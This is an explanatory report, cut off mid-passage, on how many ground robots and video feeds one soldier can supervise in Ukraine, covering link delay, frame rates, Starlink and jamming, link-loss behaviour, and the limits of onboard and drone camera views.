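# How many ground robots, and how many video feeds, one soldier can supervise

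## What the operator sees, controls and is responsible for

A ground robot, which armed forces usually call an uncrewed ground vehicle (UGV), is a vehicle that moves on land with nobody aboard. Those used in Ukraine run on tracks or wheels and mostly carry supplies forward and wounded soldiers back, though some lay or clear mines and a few carry weapons. An operator drives or supervises each robot from a distance, often from a basement or dugout, by watching video and sending commands over a radio, cable or satellite link.

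Armies would like one operator to supervise several robots. How many is possible depends on two separate limits. The first is how many video feeds a person can watch before they start to miss events (a feed is one live video stream, regardless of how many screens show it). The second is how many robots a person can be responsible for, since each will eventually need someone to steer it out of a ditch or stop it before it reaches a mine, and two may need help at the same time.

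### A supply run from the operator's seat

Indyukhova (2026), in *Russia and Ukraine wage high-tech war in the 'death zone'*, reported for the German broadcaster DW on a night of supply runs near Kupiansk, in Ukraine's Kharkiv region. At midnight, soldiers on the edge of a village hurriedly loaded quadcopters, combat gear, food and fuel onto several robots while enemy combat drones circled 5 kilometres away. The operator of the first robot to leave, nicknamed "Dream", was 40 kilometres away. A reconnaissance drone accompanied it, flown by a pilot at another command post about 20 kilometres away. The delivery was planned to take two hours, but halfway there Dream had to stop suddenly because of an enemy combat drone. About an hour later it came under attack, and people at the company's control point watched the cargo catch fire.

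An operator on such a run relies first on the robot's own camera. It sits low, as Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026) notes, so the operator sees the ground roughly as a crawling person would. More cameras help less than one might expect. In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Jorge Rivero, a retired US Marine and bomb-disposal technician, describes driving a Talon robot towards a suspected bomb in Afghanistan in 2013. None of the robot's four cameras gave a clear view of what its tracks were about to hit. Every few metres he stopped, switched feeds and tried to build a three-dimensional picture from four grainy images. Getting down one shallow ravine took him nearly forty minutes.

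Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook* reports that many robots reach Ukrainian crews without night-vision or thermal cameras, and that units fit their own. They need these cameras because they often run the robots at night to hide them from drones, according to the Lowy Institute's *Drone wall robot shield Ukraine’s military evolution*.

The overhead view is video of the robot and its surroundings from a drone above it. It shows much of what the robot's low camera misses, such as the far side of a bank or the next bend in the track. But on Dream's run, someone else flew the drone under a different command post, so an operator in that position has to ask for a look behind a tree line.

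The operator also has a digital map showing the planned route, the robot's position and whatever other units have reported along the way. Ukrainian forces share such information through Delta, the army's situational awareness software. Enemy positions on the map come from earlier reports, and the enemy may have moved since, though it is easy to mistake the map for a live picture.

The controls can be as simple as a hand-held controller, but the job is harder than that makes it look, according to an officer of the 32nd Mechanized Brigade who goes by "Witcher". He says in RBC-Ukraine's *Steel instead of soldiers* that his soldiers had to learn both to rebuild the machines and to operate them. The operator also relies on a telephone. Frontliner's *Robotic warfare* describes a launch in which a sergeant finishes loading the robot, calls the distant operator to say the team is ready, and waves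 into the camera so that the operator can see him. A minute later, the robot rolls off its trailer.

All of this depends on the link. According to Rivero, Ukrainian forces switch between direct radio, fibre-optic cable, relays on aircraft and Starlink (the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX), depending on range, terrain and jamming. CEPA's *Mechanical Medics Transform Ukraine’s Frontline* reports that one unit's mesh network, in which radios pass the signal from one to the next, typically reaches about 7 kilometres, or 30 with a transmitter on a small aircraft. Dream's operator was more than 30 kilometres away. Euromaidan Press calls Starlink the army's standard method for driving ground robots at a distance. Any of these links can lag or drop out.

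A "satellite feed" over Starlink is video from the robot's own camera, not a view from the satellite. A terminal on the robot sends the video up to the satellite, which relays it to a ground station and on to the operator's screen. Commands travel the same route in reverse. The camera and the connection therefore limit the quality of the picture. Rivero writes that Starlink terminals often provide as little as 10 megabits per second, which results in poor video.

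An imaging satellite photographs a place as it passes over, and the image may be hours or days old when a soldier opens it. The image is useful for planning, since roads, bridges and tree lines mostly stay where they are. But a soldier can't use it to decide when to stop a robot, because it won't show a drone that appeared over the road a minute ago.

Of the two services, the operator in the shelter depends on the relay, as Russia's experience shows. After Russian forces lost access to Starlink, their crews had to control ground robots with hand-held consoles from close by, with an infantry escort, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's ground drones lost Starlink*, which relays the Ukrainian military outlet ARMYinform. The source is a party to the war, so the claim deserves some caution, but an operator without the relay or another long-range link clearly has to leave the shelter.

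### What the robot does between two commands

For the operator, a robot's degree of autonomy means, in practice, what it does between one command and the next.

Under teleoperation, the operator drives continuously, and a robot that gets no command should stand still. Most ground robots still work this way. According to RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026), their operators must maintain a constant control link, and any autonomy tends to serve specific tasks, such as highlighting enemy positions that the software has identified. Such functions may be valuable, but they don't drive the robot, so a robot with a good deal of artificial intelligence can still need a full-time driver. Ihor Shmyryov, who heads the ground-robot department at Brave1, Ukraine's defence-technology agency, similarly says in UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine Builds Its Ground Robots for the Kill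 Zone* that the operator currently controls the platform, monitors it and makes the key decisions.

A semi-autonomous robot carries out part of the task between two commands, for instance by following a route. *Ukrainian AI-Powered UGV Autonomously Travels 19 km During Logistics Mission* (Militarnyi, 2026) describes the best recent example, based on an account from the Lava regiment of Ukraine's National Guard. Before the mission, a separate system travelled the route and scanned it with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and software turned the scan into a three-dimensional model of the terrain. During the mission, the robot's cameras identified the road, its edges and any obstacles, and the software chose the manoeuvres. The operator could adjust the route and set speeds for individual sections. The robot drove 93% of the 20 kilometres by itself, and the operator controlled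 it for the remaining 1.4.

The operator's role is called supervisory control. Thomas Sheridan, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology engineer who did most to establish the term, used it to describe a person who sets goals for a machine, watches it pursue them through its own control loop and steps in when needed. Between commands, the operator's hands are free, but they still have to watch the robot as it works towards its goal. Andrii Kopach, who commands the regiment's ground-robot battalion, told Militarnyi that the operator turns from a driver into a dispatcher.

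The Lava run is limited evidence because it was a single run, on a route that another machine had already scanned, and the figures come from the unit itself. UNIAN's *The world's first unmanned combat mission* claims that the robot travelled nearly 20 kilometres "without human intervention", but that is inconsistent with the 1.4 kilometres, so Militarnyi's more modest version is more credible.

Even so, 93% of the distance may not be 93% of the time, because operators take over on difficult ground, where robots move slowly. CEPA describes a navigator who helped guide a robot carrying a casualty across 1.7 kilometres of hostile ground in two and a half hours. At that pace, the Lava operator's 1.4 kilometres would take about two hours, though that operator may well have needed far less, since the robot was on a supply run over a scanned route. Share of distance is still a poor measure of how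 long an operator is busy, and therefore of whether they have time for a second robot. Kopach describes one operator supervising several vehicles as the ultimate goal, but the supply run used only one vehicle.

Driving is only part of the job. The Ukrainian Land Forces' *UGV Operator* vacancy lists operating the robot alongside preparing it for its mission, monitoring its technical condition, and coordinating with the crew, commanders and adjacent units. Software that follows a road takes over some of the driving, but the soldier keeps the other duties, and some of them grow with every robot added.

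### Knowing what is going on

The operator needs to get what researchers call situational awareness from all these pictures. Mica Endsley, an American engineer, gave the term its usual definition in 1995, with three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and anticipating what comes next.

Dream's run has an example of perceiving, understanding and anticipating. Perceiving meant learning that there was a drone in the sky near the route. Understanding meant recognising that it was an enemy combat drone looking for targets like a slow robot in the open, so Dream had to stop at once. Anticipating meant judging whether the drone would move off in the next hour, whether a stationary robot would escape notice, and whether it would be better to press on or turn back. The attack came about an hour after the halt, but halting may still have been right, since a moving robot might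 have burned sooner. The attack also illustrates how little cameras help with anticipation. They show only what is in front of them now, so the operator has to judge what will happen next from experience, the map and other people's reports.

An extra monitor helps the operator less than it seems to. It shows more, but to work out what the new picture means for the robot, the operator usually has to take attention away from another picture. Two robots on different roads double the work, because the operator has to keep two situations in mind, tracking the threats and anticipating the next hour in each.

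### Three counts that get mixed up

Claims about how many robots a soldier can handle usually give one of three numbers, often without saying which.

*Feeds per operator* is the number of live video streams one person has to watch, and it limits what the operator notices. Rivero had four in the ravine.

*Robots per operator* is the number of robots one person is responsible for at once. Rivero had one. This number and the number of video feeds can move in opposite directions. For example, a dispatcher who follows five robots on a map and opens a camera only when one reports trouble has five robots but usually no video feed. These counts don't show whether the dispatcher would find out about the trouble in time.

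*People per robot* is the total number of people needed to keep the robots working, divided by the number of robots. Armies short of soldiers care about this measure most, but it is the hardest to infer from a claim about operators.

Dream had its own operator, plus a drone pilot at another post. A photograph from that night shows two men loading Dream. A commander with the call sign "Scrooge" ran the deliveries, and the company has a mechanic, Yuriy, and a workshop for robots that come back damaged, as Dream was expected to. That makes six people, and there were probably more. But several robots went out that night, and Scrooge and Yuriy were not there for Dream alone, so six people per robot would be the wrong ratio.

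Suppose two robots each have their own operator and drone pilot, and share two loaders, a commander and a mechanic. That is eight people, or four per robot. If better software lets one operator supervise both robots, the number of robots per operator doubles from one to two, but the number of people per robot falls only from 4 to 3.5. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise the doubling, although the brigade would have saved one soldier in eight.

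The real overhead can be larger than in this example. Rivero describes engineering workshops of ten to twelve people that serve both aerial drones and ground robots inside Ukrainian brigades' unmanned-systems battalions. Frontliner's *Supply shortages and drone threats* reports that soldiers in the 33rd Mechanized Brigade spend hours charging batteries and walk several kilometres under threat of drone attack to recover robots that get stuck or run out of power. Robots that can follow a road on their own still need just as much of this work. Crew sizes vary considerably between units and tasks.

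### The scale in 2026

These runs are now routine in Ukraine. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Robots at work* (2026) reports 7,511 ground-robot missions in January and 25,143 in August, with the number rising every month in between. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026) reports a record 31,398 in October, or about a thousand a day.

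Ukraine's Ministry of Defence describes the January-to-August figures as logistics and evacuation missions, in which robots carry ammunition, water and food forward and bring wounded soldiers back. In the spring, however, the ministry's *Over 9,000 frontline missions in March* described what seems to be the same March count as "combat and logistical". The difference is probably small. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, which has a battalion just for ground robots, combat makes up 2% of the robots' tasks and logistics or evacuation roughly 95%, according to War on the Rocks' *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (2026).

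UA.NEWS's *In September, Mission Control recorded more than 1.8 million mission results* (2026) cites the ministry for a larger total of nearly 168,000 logistics missions by ground robots between March and 1 October, as recorded in Mission Control, the part of Delta where units report results. The monthly series adds up to 95,906 for March to August, and September must have been below October's record, so its total for the seven months is less than 128,000. The monthly series may come from the scheme that awards units points for successful missions, which they can spend on equipment, while Mission Control holds every report, but this is a guess. The monthly series is safer for following the trend because it has run on the same system all year.

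Some of the growth in missions comes from more units taking part. According to Ukrinform's *Ground-based robotic systems carry out more than 50,000 logistics, evacuation missions*, the number of units reporting robot missions rose from 117 to 230 in five months. The year's total had just passed 50,000 missions, which dates the announcement to about the start of June. Monthly missions also nearly doubled between January and May. Dividing monthly missions by the number of units gives a little over 60 per unit at both the start and the end. The dates do not line up exactly, but the typical unit does not seem to have got more runs out of its robots over that period.

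The totals count missions, so they don't show how many robots a Ukrainian operator supervises. A mission may be one robot's trip with one operator, a drone pilot and half a dozen helpers, or it may involve far fewer people.

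## The link: delay, frame rate and lost connections

By the time a video frame reaches the operator's screen, the robot has already moved, and the operator's command takes more time to travel back. This delay limits how fast the robot can safely go and affects how closely the operator has to watch it. If the link fails, the operator can't control the robot until the connection returns.

### From the camera to the screen and back

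The camera collects light and reads out an image, a computer on the robot compresses it, and a radio, cable or satellite link carries it to the shelter. There another computer decompresses it, and the monitor draws it at its next refresh. The time from an event in front of the camera to its appearance on the screen is the end-to-end delay, which engineers also call glass-to-glass latency. Sending a command back and waiting for the robot to respond takes more time. Some papers include this time in "end-to-end" delay, so two published figures can differ by a factor of two even when the systems are equally fast.

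Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, timed both directions on a remotely driven car in Luxembourg. They fixed one gyroscope to the operator's steering wheel and another to the car's, which showed how long the car took to copy a turn. For the picture, they lit an LED in front of the car's camera and caught its appearance with a light sensor on the operator's monitor. These are their averages over a commercial 5G network:

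| Step | Delay (ms, rounded) |
|---|---|
| Camera | 120 |
| Processing in the car | 39 |
| Network | 15 |
| Processing at the operator's station | 11 |
| Monitor | 8 |
| **Picture, total** | **193** |
| Operator's steering wheel | 5 |
| Processing the command, both ends | 20 |
| Network | 10 |
| Car's response | 270 |
| **Command, total** | **306** |

Provost and colleagues could not time the camera or the car's response directly, so they estimated both by subtracting the other steps from the totals. Even with that uncertainty, the network accounts for only about 25 of the 499 milliseconds, so a faster radio would hardly have helped. However, the car stood in a car park with the operator in a building nearby, and patchy coverage on a real drive could make the network's share much larger. A tracked robot with electric motors has no steering column and may respond sooner than the car did, but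 a slow camera would add the same delay on either vehicle.

Other tests of remotely driven cars found similar video delays. *Open Source Software for Teleoperated Driving* (2021) reports about 104 milliseconds for its Audi, even over a cable. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025), an earlier test on the Luxembourg car, found an average of 202 milliseconds, with peaks above 300. Cauchi, Solida and colleagues in Modena mostly measured 150 to 160 milliseconds in the laboratory for *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026). They added 2 to 3 milliseconds for short-range roadside radio or 18 to 20 for 5G, and consider the total good enough for remote driving. That total is slightly above the 100 to 150 milliseconds they give as the usual target, however, and does not include the delay in sending commands to the car.

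Compression delay can vary more than radio delay. *Low latency communication over commercially available LTE and remote driving* (2022) puts it at 17 to 120 milliseconds. Manufacturers' delay figures also need checking, because software can time only the steps it takes part in. *TeleMultiStream* (2026), a robot-control system with a video headset, starts timing when the camera outputs a finished frame and stops before the display shows it. Capturing the missing intervals requires an external optical measurement, like the LED in Luxembourg.

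### Radio, fibre and two kinds of satellite

Over the distances in Ukraine, the signal's travel time by radio or fibre is negligible. Dream's operator was 40 kilometres away, and a signal covers that distance in about 0.13 milliseconds by radio and 0.2 by fibre. Each relay adds some processing time. Radio and fibre differ mainly in reliability and range. Hills and jammers can block radio, while fibre is immune to jamming but can snag or break, and its spool limits the robot's range.

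The higher a satellite orbits, the longer the delay. Starlink's satellites orbit at roughly 550 kilometres, so a signal needs at least 4 milliseconds to go up and come down again. A geostationary satellite stays above one point on the equator, so the dish never has to follow it, but it orbits at 35,786 kilometres. A signal takes about 240 milliseconds to go up and down, and the command takes another 240. On such a link, the Luxembourg car's half-second delay would become roughly 950 milliseconds, even if the satellite equipment added none.

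Real Starlink delays are longer than the 4-millisecond minimum because the signal also passes through ground stations and the internet. *Network Characteristics of LEO Satellite Constellations* (2022) gives an average of around 50 milliseconds for a stationary dish. With that delay, switching the Luxembourg car from 5G to Starlink would have added perhaps 25 milliseconds, which its driver would hardly have noticed.

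A moving dish did much worse. In a half-hour test on a car travelling at 40 to 70 kilometres per hour, the delay rose above 200 milliseconds at least twice a minute on average, and eight times in the worst minute. One spike coincided with a right-hand turn, and passing trees may have caused others. Starlink did not fully support moving vehicles at the time, so newer equipment should do better. A ground robot is slower than the car, but it tilts on rough ground and often drives beside trees for cover. The kit also typically took three to seven minutes to come online, and sometimes more than twenty, so a terminal that loses power halfway along a route could leave its robot stranded for that long.

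### How far the robot travels unseen

If the picture is 200 milliseconds old, a robot moving at 5 kilometres per hour, a walking pace, has travelled 28 centimetres since it was taken. At 20 kilometres per hour, it has travelled 1.1 metres. If the command then takes another 300 milliseconds, the distances grow to about 70 centimetres and 2.8 metres. The full time from event to stop also includes the operator's reaction and the robot's braking, which add to these distances.

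Seventy centimetres may not matter on a wide track, but beside a ditch or a mine it could be enough to lose the robot. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* concludes that the car's delay allows safe driving below 20 kilometres per hour, but a robot on a broken field road has less room for error.

### Moving and waiting

Delay also changes how people drive. An operator turns the robot, sees nothing happen and turns it further. By the time the picture catches up, the robot has turned too far. The correction arrives late as well, and the robot can end up weaving from side to side.

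Researchers first studied the effects of delay with mechanical arms. Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, measured how long people took to finish a simple task when their commands reached a remote manipulator late. The extra time far exceeded the delay. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, tested simple and complex tasks and found that most operators spontaneously adopted a strategy he called "move-and-wait", in which they made a small movement, stopped until they could see its result, and then made the next one.

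The method is slow but predictable. Each wait costs roughly one round trip, so:

total time ≈ time without delay + (number of waits × round-trip delay)

A robot travelling at 5 kilometres per hour takes 12 minutes to cover a kilometre. If its operator has to stop and check every five metres, and the signal's round trip takes a second, the 200 waits add more than three minutes. If bad ground forces a check every metre, the waits add nearly 17 minutes. The operator's thinking time and the robot's stopping and starting add more. Ferrell found that the effect of delay depends on how much a person can do before they need to look again.

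In *Human-Robot Interface*, Chen, Haas and colleagues (2006) reviewed such experiments for the US Army Research Laboratory. According to their review, operators switch to moving and waiting when the delay reaches about one second. A geostationary link would bring the Luxembourg car's delay close to that, while Starlink's average delay would keep it well below.

Shorter delays also impair performance, but how much depends heavily on the task. In one driving simulator, a delay of 170 milliseconds made drivers control the vehicle significantly worse. In a pointing task, increasing the delay from 8 to 225 milliseconds made movements take 64% longer and more than tripled the error rate. In another study, performance on a tracking task did not drop until the delay passed one second, but participants took longer to insert and extract objects once the delay passed half a second. Precise work suffers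 first, so an operator who can drive a robot on an open road may find it hard to control at a narrow bridge.

Remote driving therefore has no single delay above which it fails. Provost and colleagues cite 500 milliseconds as the point where performance becomes unacceptable, which would put the delay in their own car right at the limit. That number comes from a 2002 study of multiplayer games, and it seems a poor basis for deciding whether a slow supply robot can be driven remotely.

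Operators can learn to anticipate a steady delay, so it is easier to work with than a changing one. Chen and colleagues report that operators tend to over-steer and repeat commands when the delay is unpredictable, and that a short but variable delay may do more harm than a longer fixed one. Spikes in Starlink's delay therefore probably matter more than its average.

Sheridan's remedies were supervisory control and predictor displays. Supervisory control reduces the number of waits because a robot that can follow a road by itself may cover hundreds of metres before the operator has to check the result. A predictor display draws the robot's expected position over the delayed video. In one experiment that Chen and colleagues describe, people using such a display finished their routes 17% faster, with a fifth as many collisions. The display also showed distances in three dimensions, so prediction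 may account for only part of the improvement.

According to TechRadar's *Ukraine's army is turning Humvees into remote-controlled vehicles connected by Starlink*, the Kaban conversion kit overlays a predicted trajectory to help the operator manoeuvre. The overlay can show where the Humvee is probably going, but it can't show a crater or a person the camera hasn't yet shown.

### Frame rate and data rate

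The picture also goes out of date between frames. At 10 frames a second, a robot moving at 5 kilometres per hour travels 14 centimetres between frames, and one moving at 20 kilometres per hour travels 56 centimetres.

Chen and Thropp (2007) surveyed more than 50 studies in *Review of Low Frame Rate Effects on Human Performance* and found strong support for a threshold of around 15 frames a second for many tasks, with acceptable performance at around 10. The review by Chen and colleagues gives a lower minimum of eight for ground robots, based on an experiment that compared 2, 4, 8 and 16. Low rates such as two or four frames a second made people slower and the work harder. But navigation errors, target identification and situational awareness did not differ significantly across the four rates. A separate study of ground vehicles found that driving performance was no worse at 7.5 frames a second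 than at 30.

Ten frames a second should usually be enough for slow driving. It is plausibly too few for fast driving, because people judge speed and motion less well at low frame rates and the robot moves further between frames. However, the experimental evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that ordinary driving needs at least eight to ten frames a second. An operator with a poor picture can also slow down, although this leaves the robot exposed for longer.

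At a fixed data rate, a higher frame rate leaves less data for the detail in each picture. Uncompressed colour video of 1,280 by 720 pixels, with 24 bits per pixel and 30 frames a second, takes about 660 megabits per second. Rivero reports 10 megabits per second for some Starlink terminals in Ukraine, so the video would have to be compressed about 66-fold to fit. Halving the frame rate to 15 doubles the data available for each picture, which is usually worthwhile when the operator needs to tell a shadow from a hole.

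A steady 10 megabits per second would, however, carry seven video streams like the Luxembourg car's, which used about 1.4. Rivero's essay for the Modern War Institute blames the low rate for poor video, but it is hard to judge picture quality from a single speed reading. The speed may at times have dropped well below 10, or the figure may be for downloads, while the robot's video depends on the slower upload speed. Several cameras on one robot would also have to share the connection.

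### Starlink and jamming

In January 2026 a Russian robot operator with the call sign "Yenot" was asked about electronic warfare and told the state news agency TASS that there were no obstacles for satellite control. TASS reported this as immunity in its headline, *Ground-based robotic systems immune to EW when controlled via satellite*. But Yenot also said it depended on clear weather, which a supply service can't count on: "If it's not raining, if the sky is clear, we can go anywhere."

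Eugene, a company commander in Ukraine's 92nd Assault Brigade, gave a different account, telling CEPA that trees and jamming both make Starlink unreliable and that heavy jamming can cut it completely. A terminal uses GPS to locate itself and connect to the satellites, so an enemy can interfere with it by jamming GPS. Yenot also considered his robot's low-frequency radio very hard to jam, but Rivero writes that Ukrainian operators struggle to keep links open under Russian jamming and interference from their own side's equipment.

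These accounts may describe different equipment on different parts of the front. It is credible that a satellite link is often harder to jam than a radio on the ground, since the terminal points at the sky and the jammer usually sits near the horizon. The claim that a satellite link is immune to jamming is not credible. The link can also disappear without jamming, as it did when Russian crews lost access to Starlink.

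The evacuation that took two and a half hours to cover 1.7 kilometres is the clearest example of the harm a bad link can do. Eugene, who was navigating for another unit that relied on Starlink alone, blames the slow pace on a connection that dropped every five metres. Taken literally, that means about 340 interruptions, and the robot averaged 26 seconds for every five metres. Driving that distance at walking pace takes under four seconds. The robot spent the rest of the time in the open on an ordinary road, carrying a wounded soldier, in a zone where Eugene says no person could have stayed exposed. He called its survival luck and guessed that 95 out of 100 such missions would fail.

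This run shows how a poor link can take up an operator's whole attention. Nobody could have looked after a second robot in the few seconds between dropouts. But the account is one officer's recollection, "every five metres" is surely a round figure, and the run was not typical. On a supply mission that CEPA followed, Eugene's unit got a robot to the front line in less than an hour.

Eugene's unit tries not to depend on any one link. Its delivery robot has 16 connection access points and switches automatically to the best, and the unit sometimes sends another robot ahead as a relay. The Modena test shows why it helps to combine different kinds of link. Cauchi and colleagues sent every packet of video over roadside radio and 5G at the same time. The radio was faster and nearly perfect within its coverage, but cut out abruptly outside it. 5G reached the whole route, but it lost about a tenth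 of its packets in places because of buildings and busy cells, and it had gaps on a few stretches.

Backup links help less if the same thing disables all of them. Robots on the same road can also lose their links together, because they pass the same trees and the same jammer. An operator who could handle one dropout at a time may then face several at once.

### When the link fails

A robot that receives no commands cannot directly distinguish an idle operator from a lost connection. The control station therefore usually sends messages continuously, even when the operator changes nothing, and the robot measures the time since the last message arrived. The Luxembourg station sent a command every 10 milliseconds.

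How long the robot should wait before reacting to a lost connection is a compromise. If it reacts after a tenth of a second, it may halt at every spike in Starlink's delay. If it waits two seconds, it travels almost 3 metres without control at 5 kilometres per hour and 11 metres at 20. After the wait, it can stop, continue or return.

Stopping when the link fails is the simplest choice and the safest for anyone nearby. The Ukrainian company Drone Fight Group chose it for its Kaban kit, and has delivered three Humvees converted with the kit to Ukrainian units. TechRadar reports that Kaban uses Starlink as its main link, falls back on analogue video and radio, and stops the vehicle automatically if the link fails entirely. This makes sense for a Humvee, which weighs several tonnes and could easily kill a soldier on the road if it kept moving uncontrolled. However, a large stationary vehicle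 is easy for a drone to find.

If a hill or a building blocked the link, a stopped robot may be stuck, because the link won't return while the robot stays where it is. Someone may have to fetch it, which is the risk the robot was meant to remove. Rivero's bomb-disposal team in Afghanistan regularly lost contact with its robot, especially around buildings and ditches. Lost contact was the team's most common cause of mission failure, and the team leader then had to walk up and disarm the bomb by hand. Eugene's unit has a robot with a welded hook, "Mr. Hook", for dragging broken-down robots home. That spares a soldier the walk but takes up a second robot and its crew for the evening.

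Continuing without a link suits a robot that can follow a road without help, particularly if the dead spot is short and the crew knows about it. It might have saved the evacuation robot hours of stopping and starting. But nobody can stop the robot if a soldier steps into its path or the road has changed since the last run. The robot also needs an accurate position. When GPS fails, Kaban's operator can correct the vehicle's position by hand on the map, but only while the link works.

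The advantage of returning along the same track is that the robot had a connection there a moment ago. It may need to go back only a few metres to reconnect, and the operator can then choose another route. If it goes all the way home, the supplies don't arrive, it may carry a casualty in the wrong direction, and a drone could follow it back to the crew that launched it. A robot with a trailer may not be able to reverse at all.

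A sensible setting could combine these by having the robot stop at once, wait briefly, then back up to the last point with a good signal. The crew might choose a different rule for a stretch where stopping would be fatal, such as an exposed crossroads. A robot with these rules can handle a short gap without its operator, which lengthens its neglect time (how long it can go without attention). But the operator still needs some way to know that the link failed, because a frozen picture of an empty road looks much like a live one.

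## What the onboard and overhead views show and hide

Even over a perfect link, the operator sees only what the cameras face. The robot's camera sits close to the ground and points along it, while a drone's camera points down from tens of metres up. Each view shows things the other misses, but fitting the two together while the robot is moving takes time and attention, so a second view doesn't always help.

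### Looking along the ground

The onboard camera gives the best view of whatever the robot is about to touch, such as a loose wire or a branch low enough to catch the cargo, but its field of view is narrow. A 60-degree lens covers a sixth of the circle around the robot. Half a metre from the lens, the picture is only 58 centimetres wide, so the operator of a metre-wide robot can't see what is right in front of its tracks.

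A robot's camera captures only part of the scene, so the operator has to keep moving it to learn what a person on the spot would learn by glancing around, as Chen and colleagues explain in their 2006 review for the US Army. Researchers call this the "keyhole" effect, and David Woods and three colleagues discussed it in 2004. The operator also has to remember what the camera showed before it turned away. People often remember too little of one view to compare it with the next, so they can miss a change that happened while the camera pointed elsewhere.

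Extra cameras don't necessarily solve this. Jorge Rivero's robot in the Afghan ravine had four, but they gave him no view straight down. He needed one because he suspected a pressure-plate bomb, which goes off when something presses on it. He writes in his Modern War Institute essay that the only way to understand the robot's surroundings was to raise a camera mast on the team's armoured vehicle. His team and the soldiers guarding it were exposed the whole time.

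Low cameras are especially bad at showing ditches. Suppose a ditch one metre wide lies five metres ahead of a camera half a metre above the ground. The camera looks over the near edge and sees only the top of the far wall:

visible depth = ditch width × camera height ÷ distance = 1 × 0.5 ÷ 5 = 0.1 metres

From five metres away, a camera half a metre above the ground shows the operator only the top ten centimetres of the far wall of a metre-wide trench, so a shallow rut and a trench a metre deep can look much the same. A person standing in the robot's place, with eyes 1.7 metres up, would see 34 centimetres. The robot can drive closer, and from one metre away its camera would see half a metre down. But with the same half-second round-trip delay as the remotely driven car in Luxembourg, a robot at walking pace would cover 70 centimetres of that last metre before it began to respond to what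 the camera saw.

Video from a single camera also compresses depth, and the low position of a ground robot's camera makes this worse. Operators instead judge depth from shadows, overlapping objects, and the sizes of familiar things. These cues were scarce in the rubble of the World Trade Center in 2001, where rescue teams used small robots to search for victims. According to the 2006 review, operators had trouble judging how big an opening was and whether the robot could climb over an obstacle. One robot got stuck on a metal rod, and its operator couldn't tell why from the video.

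An operator can also misjudge slopes, because a fixed camera tilts with the robot and evenly sloping ground looks level unless the picture includes a horizon or a wall. In 1991, McGovern identified this misperception as a major contributing cause of accidents with remotely driven vehicles at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico. A tilt reading on the screen would supply the missing information, but the operator would still have to look at it.

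Wide-angle lenses and stereo video can both help drivers, but they have drawbacks. A wide-angle lens shows more of the surroundings, which helps with turning and navigating unfamiliar terrain. However, it spreads the same number of pixels over a larger scene and makes the vehicle seem faster, so drivers tend to slow down. It can also cause motion sickness. Stereo video, which gives each eye its own picture, made a significant difference to how many obstacles drivers hit in a 1998 experiment by Scribner and Gombash, and related research suggests that it helps people spot holes and ditches. But it also tended to increase motion sickness and stress, and an experiment with shipboard cranes found no benefit for depth perception.

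Hughes and Lewis found in 2004 that a camera that turns independently of the robot is useful for searching. It lets the operator check a side road without turning the robot, but the operator may not be watching the ground ahead while doing so.

### Looking down from a drone

The overhead view shows the whole route. An operator can see, for example, that a wreck blocks the road after the next bend, that there is room to drive around it, and that someone is approaching from the far side. For this reason, Rivero argues that quadcopters overhead should supply ground robots with navigation data. The robot also appears in the drone's picture, so the operator can judge sizes against it. If the robot is a metre wide, a gap that looks one and a half times as wide is about a metre and a half.

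How much detail the operator sees depends on the drone's height. A camera pointing straight down from 50 metres through a 60-degree lens covers a strip about 58 metres wide. In a picture 1,280 pixels wide, each pixel covers 4.5 centimetres of ground. The robot is 22 pixels wide, and an anti-tank mine 30 centimetres across is about seven. From 100 metres, the mine is three pixels wide, and video compression may blur it into the grass. At that height, the drone is useful for choosing a route, but the operator shouldn't rely on it to find mines.

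The straight-down view makes the ground look flat. From 50 metres up, the bottom of a ditch one metre deep is 51 metres away, so objects there look only 2% smaller than they would at the top, which an operator probably won't notice. Long shadows reveal banks and ditches when the sun is low, but they are missing at night, when Ukrainian crews often run their robots. From above, a clear line across a field could be a gentle track or a bank the robot can't climb.

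Trees and roofs can completely hide the ground from a friendly drone overhead. This is a particular problem for robots that drive beside trees for cover, because the branches that hide them from the enemy also hide them from the drone.

A drone would probably have saved Rivero time in the ravine. It could have shown him where the ravine led and how his robot's tracks lined up with the rocks, so he would have had to switch cameras less often. But he would still have had trouble judging from directly above how steep the sides were, and no ordinary camera can show a pressure plate under the soil.

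### Fitting two pictures together

To use both views, the operator has to rotate one of them mentally. Suppose the robot is driving south and north is at the top of the drone's view. A turning on the robot's left leads east, so it appears on the right of the drone's view. In a 1971 experiment, Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler asked people whether two drawings showed the same solid shape, and people took longer to answer when the angle between the drawings was larger. The operator has to solve the same kind of problem as the robot approaches a junction.

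The operator also has to match objects that differ in scale and appearance between the two views. A rut that fills a third of the onboard picture may be a few pixels wide from above. A tree appears as a trunk on one screen and a crown on the other, and in a row of similar trees the operator can easily pick the wrong one. The operator can turn the robot slightly and see how both pictures change, but that also takes time.

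The two feeds are harder to match if one is delayed more than the other. On a run like Dream's, the drone's pilot sits at a different command post, so the overhead video may reach the robot's operator by a longer route. If the overhead video arrives one second later than the onboard video, a robot moving at walking pace appears 1.4 metres behind its position in the onboard view. The operator may then think the robot still has room to move when it has almost reached a ditch.

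People also tend to rely on one view and neglect the other. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a later review for the US Army, describes an experiment by Thomas and Wickens in which participants fixed their attention on the ground-level view and missed information in the overhead one. But the review also describes research using gaming technology in which participants preferred drones even though they performed better with ground robots.

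These results conflict, perhaps because the tasks and displays differed. A ground-level view can hold the attention of someone who feels immersed in the scene, while someone looking for targets may prefer to see the whole area. In both cases, adding a second view did not ensure that people used it well.

### When a drone's view helped

Chen and Clark (2008), in *Uav-Guided Navigation For Ground Robot Operations*, tested whether a drone's view helps people drive a ground robot. In a simulated reconnaissance mission, participants had to steer the robot to targets without a drone, with video from a very small drone, or with video from a larger drone, either shown in a fixed orientation or filmed from an orbit.

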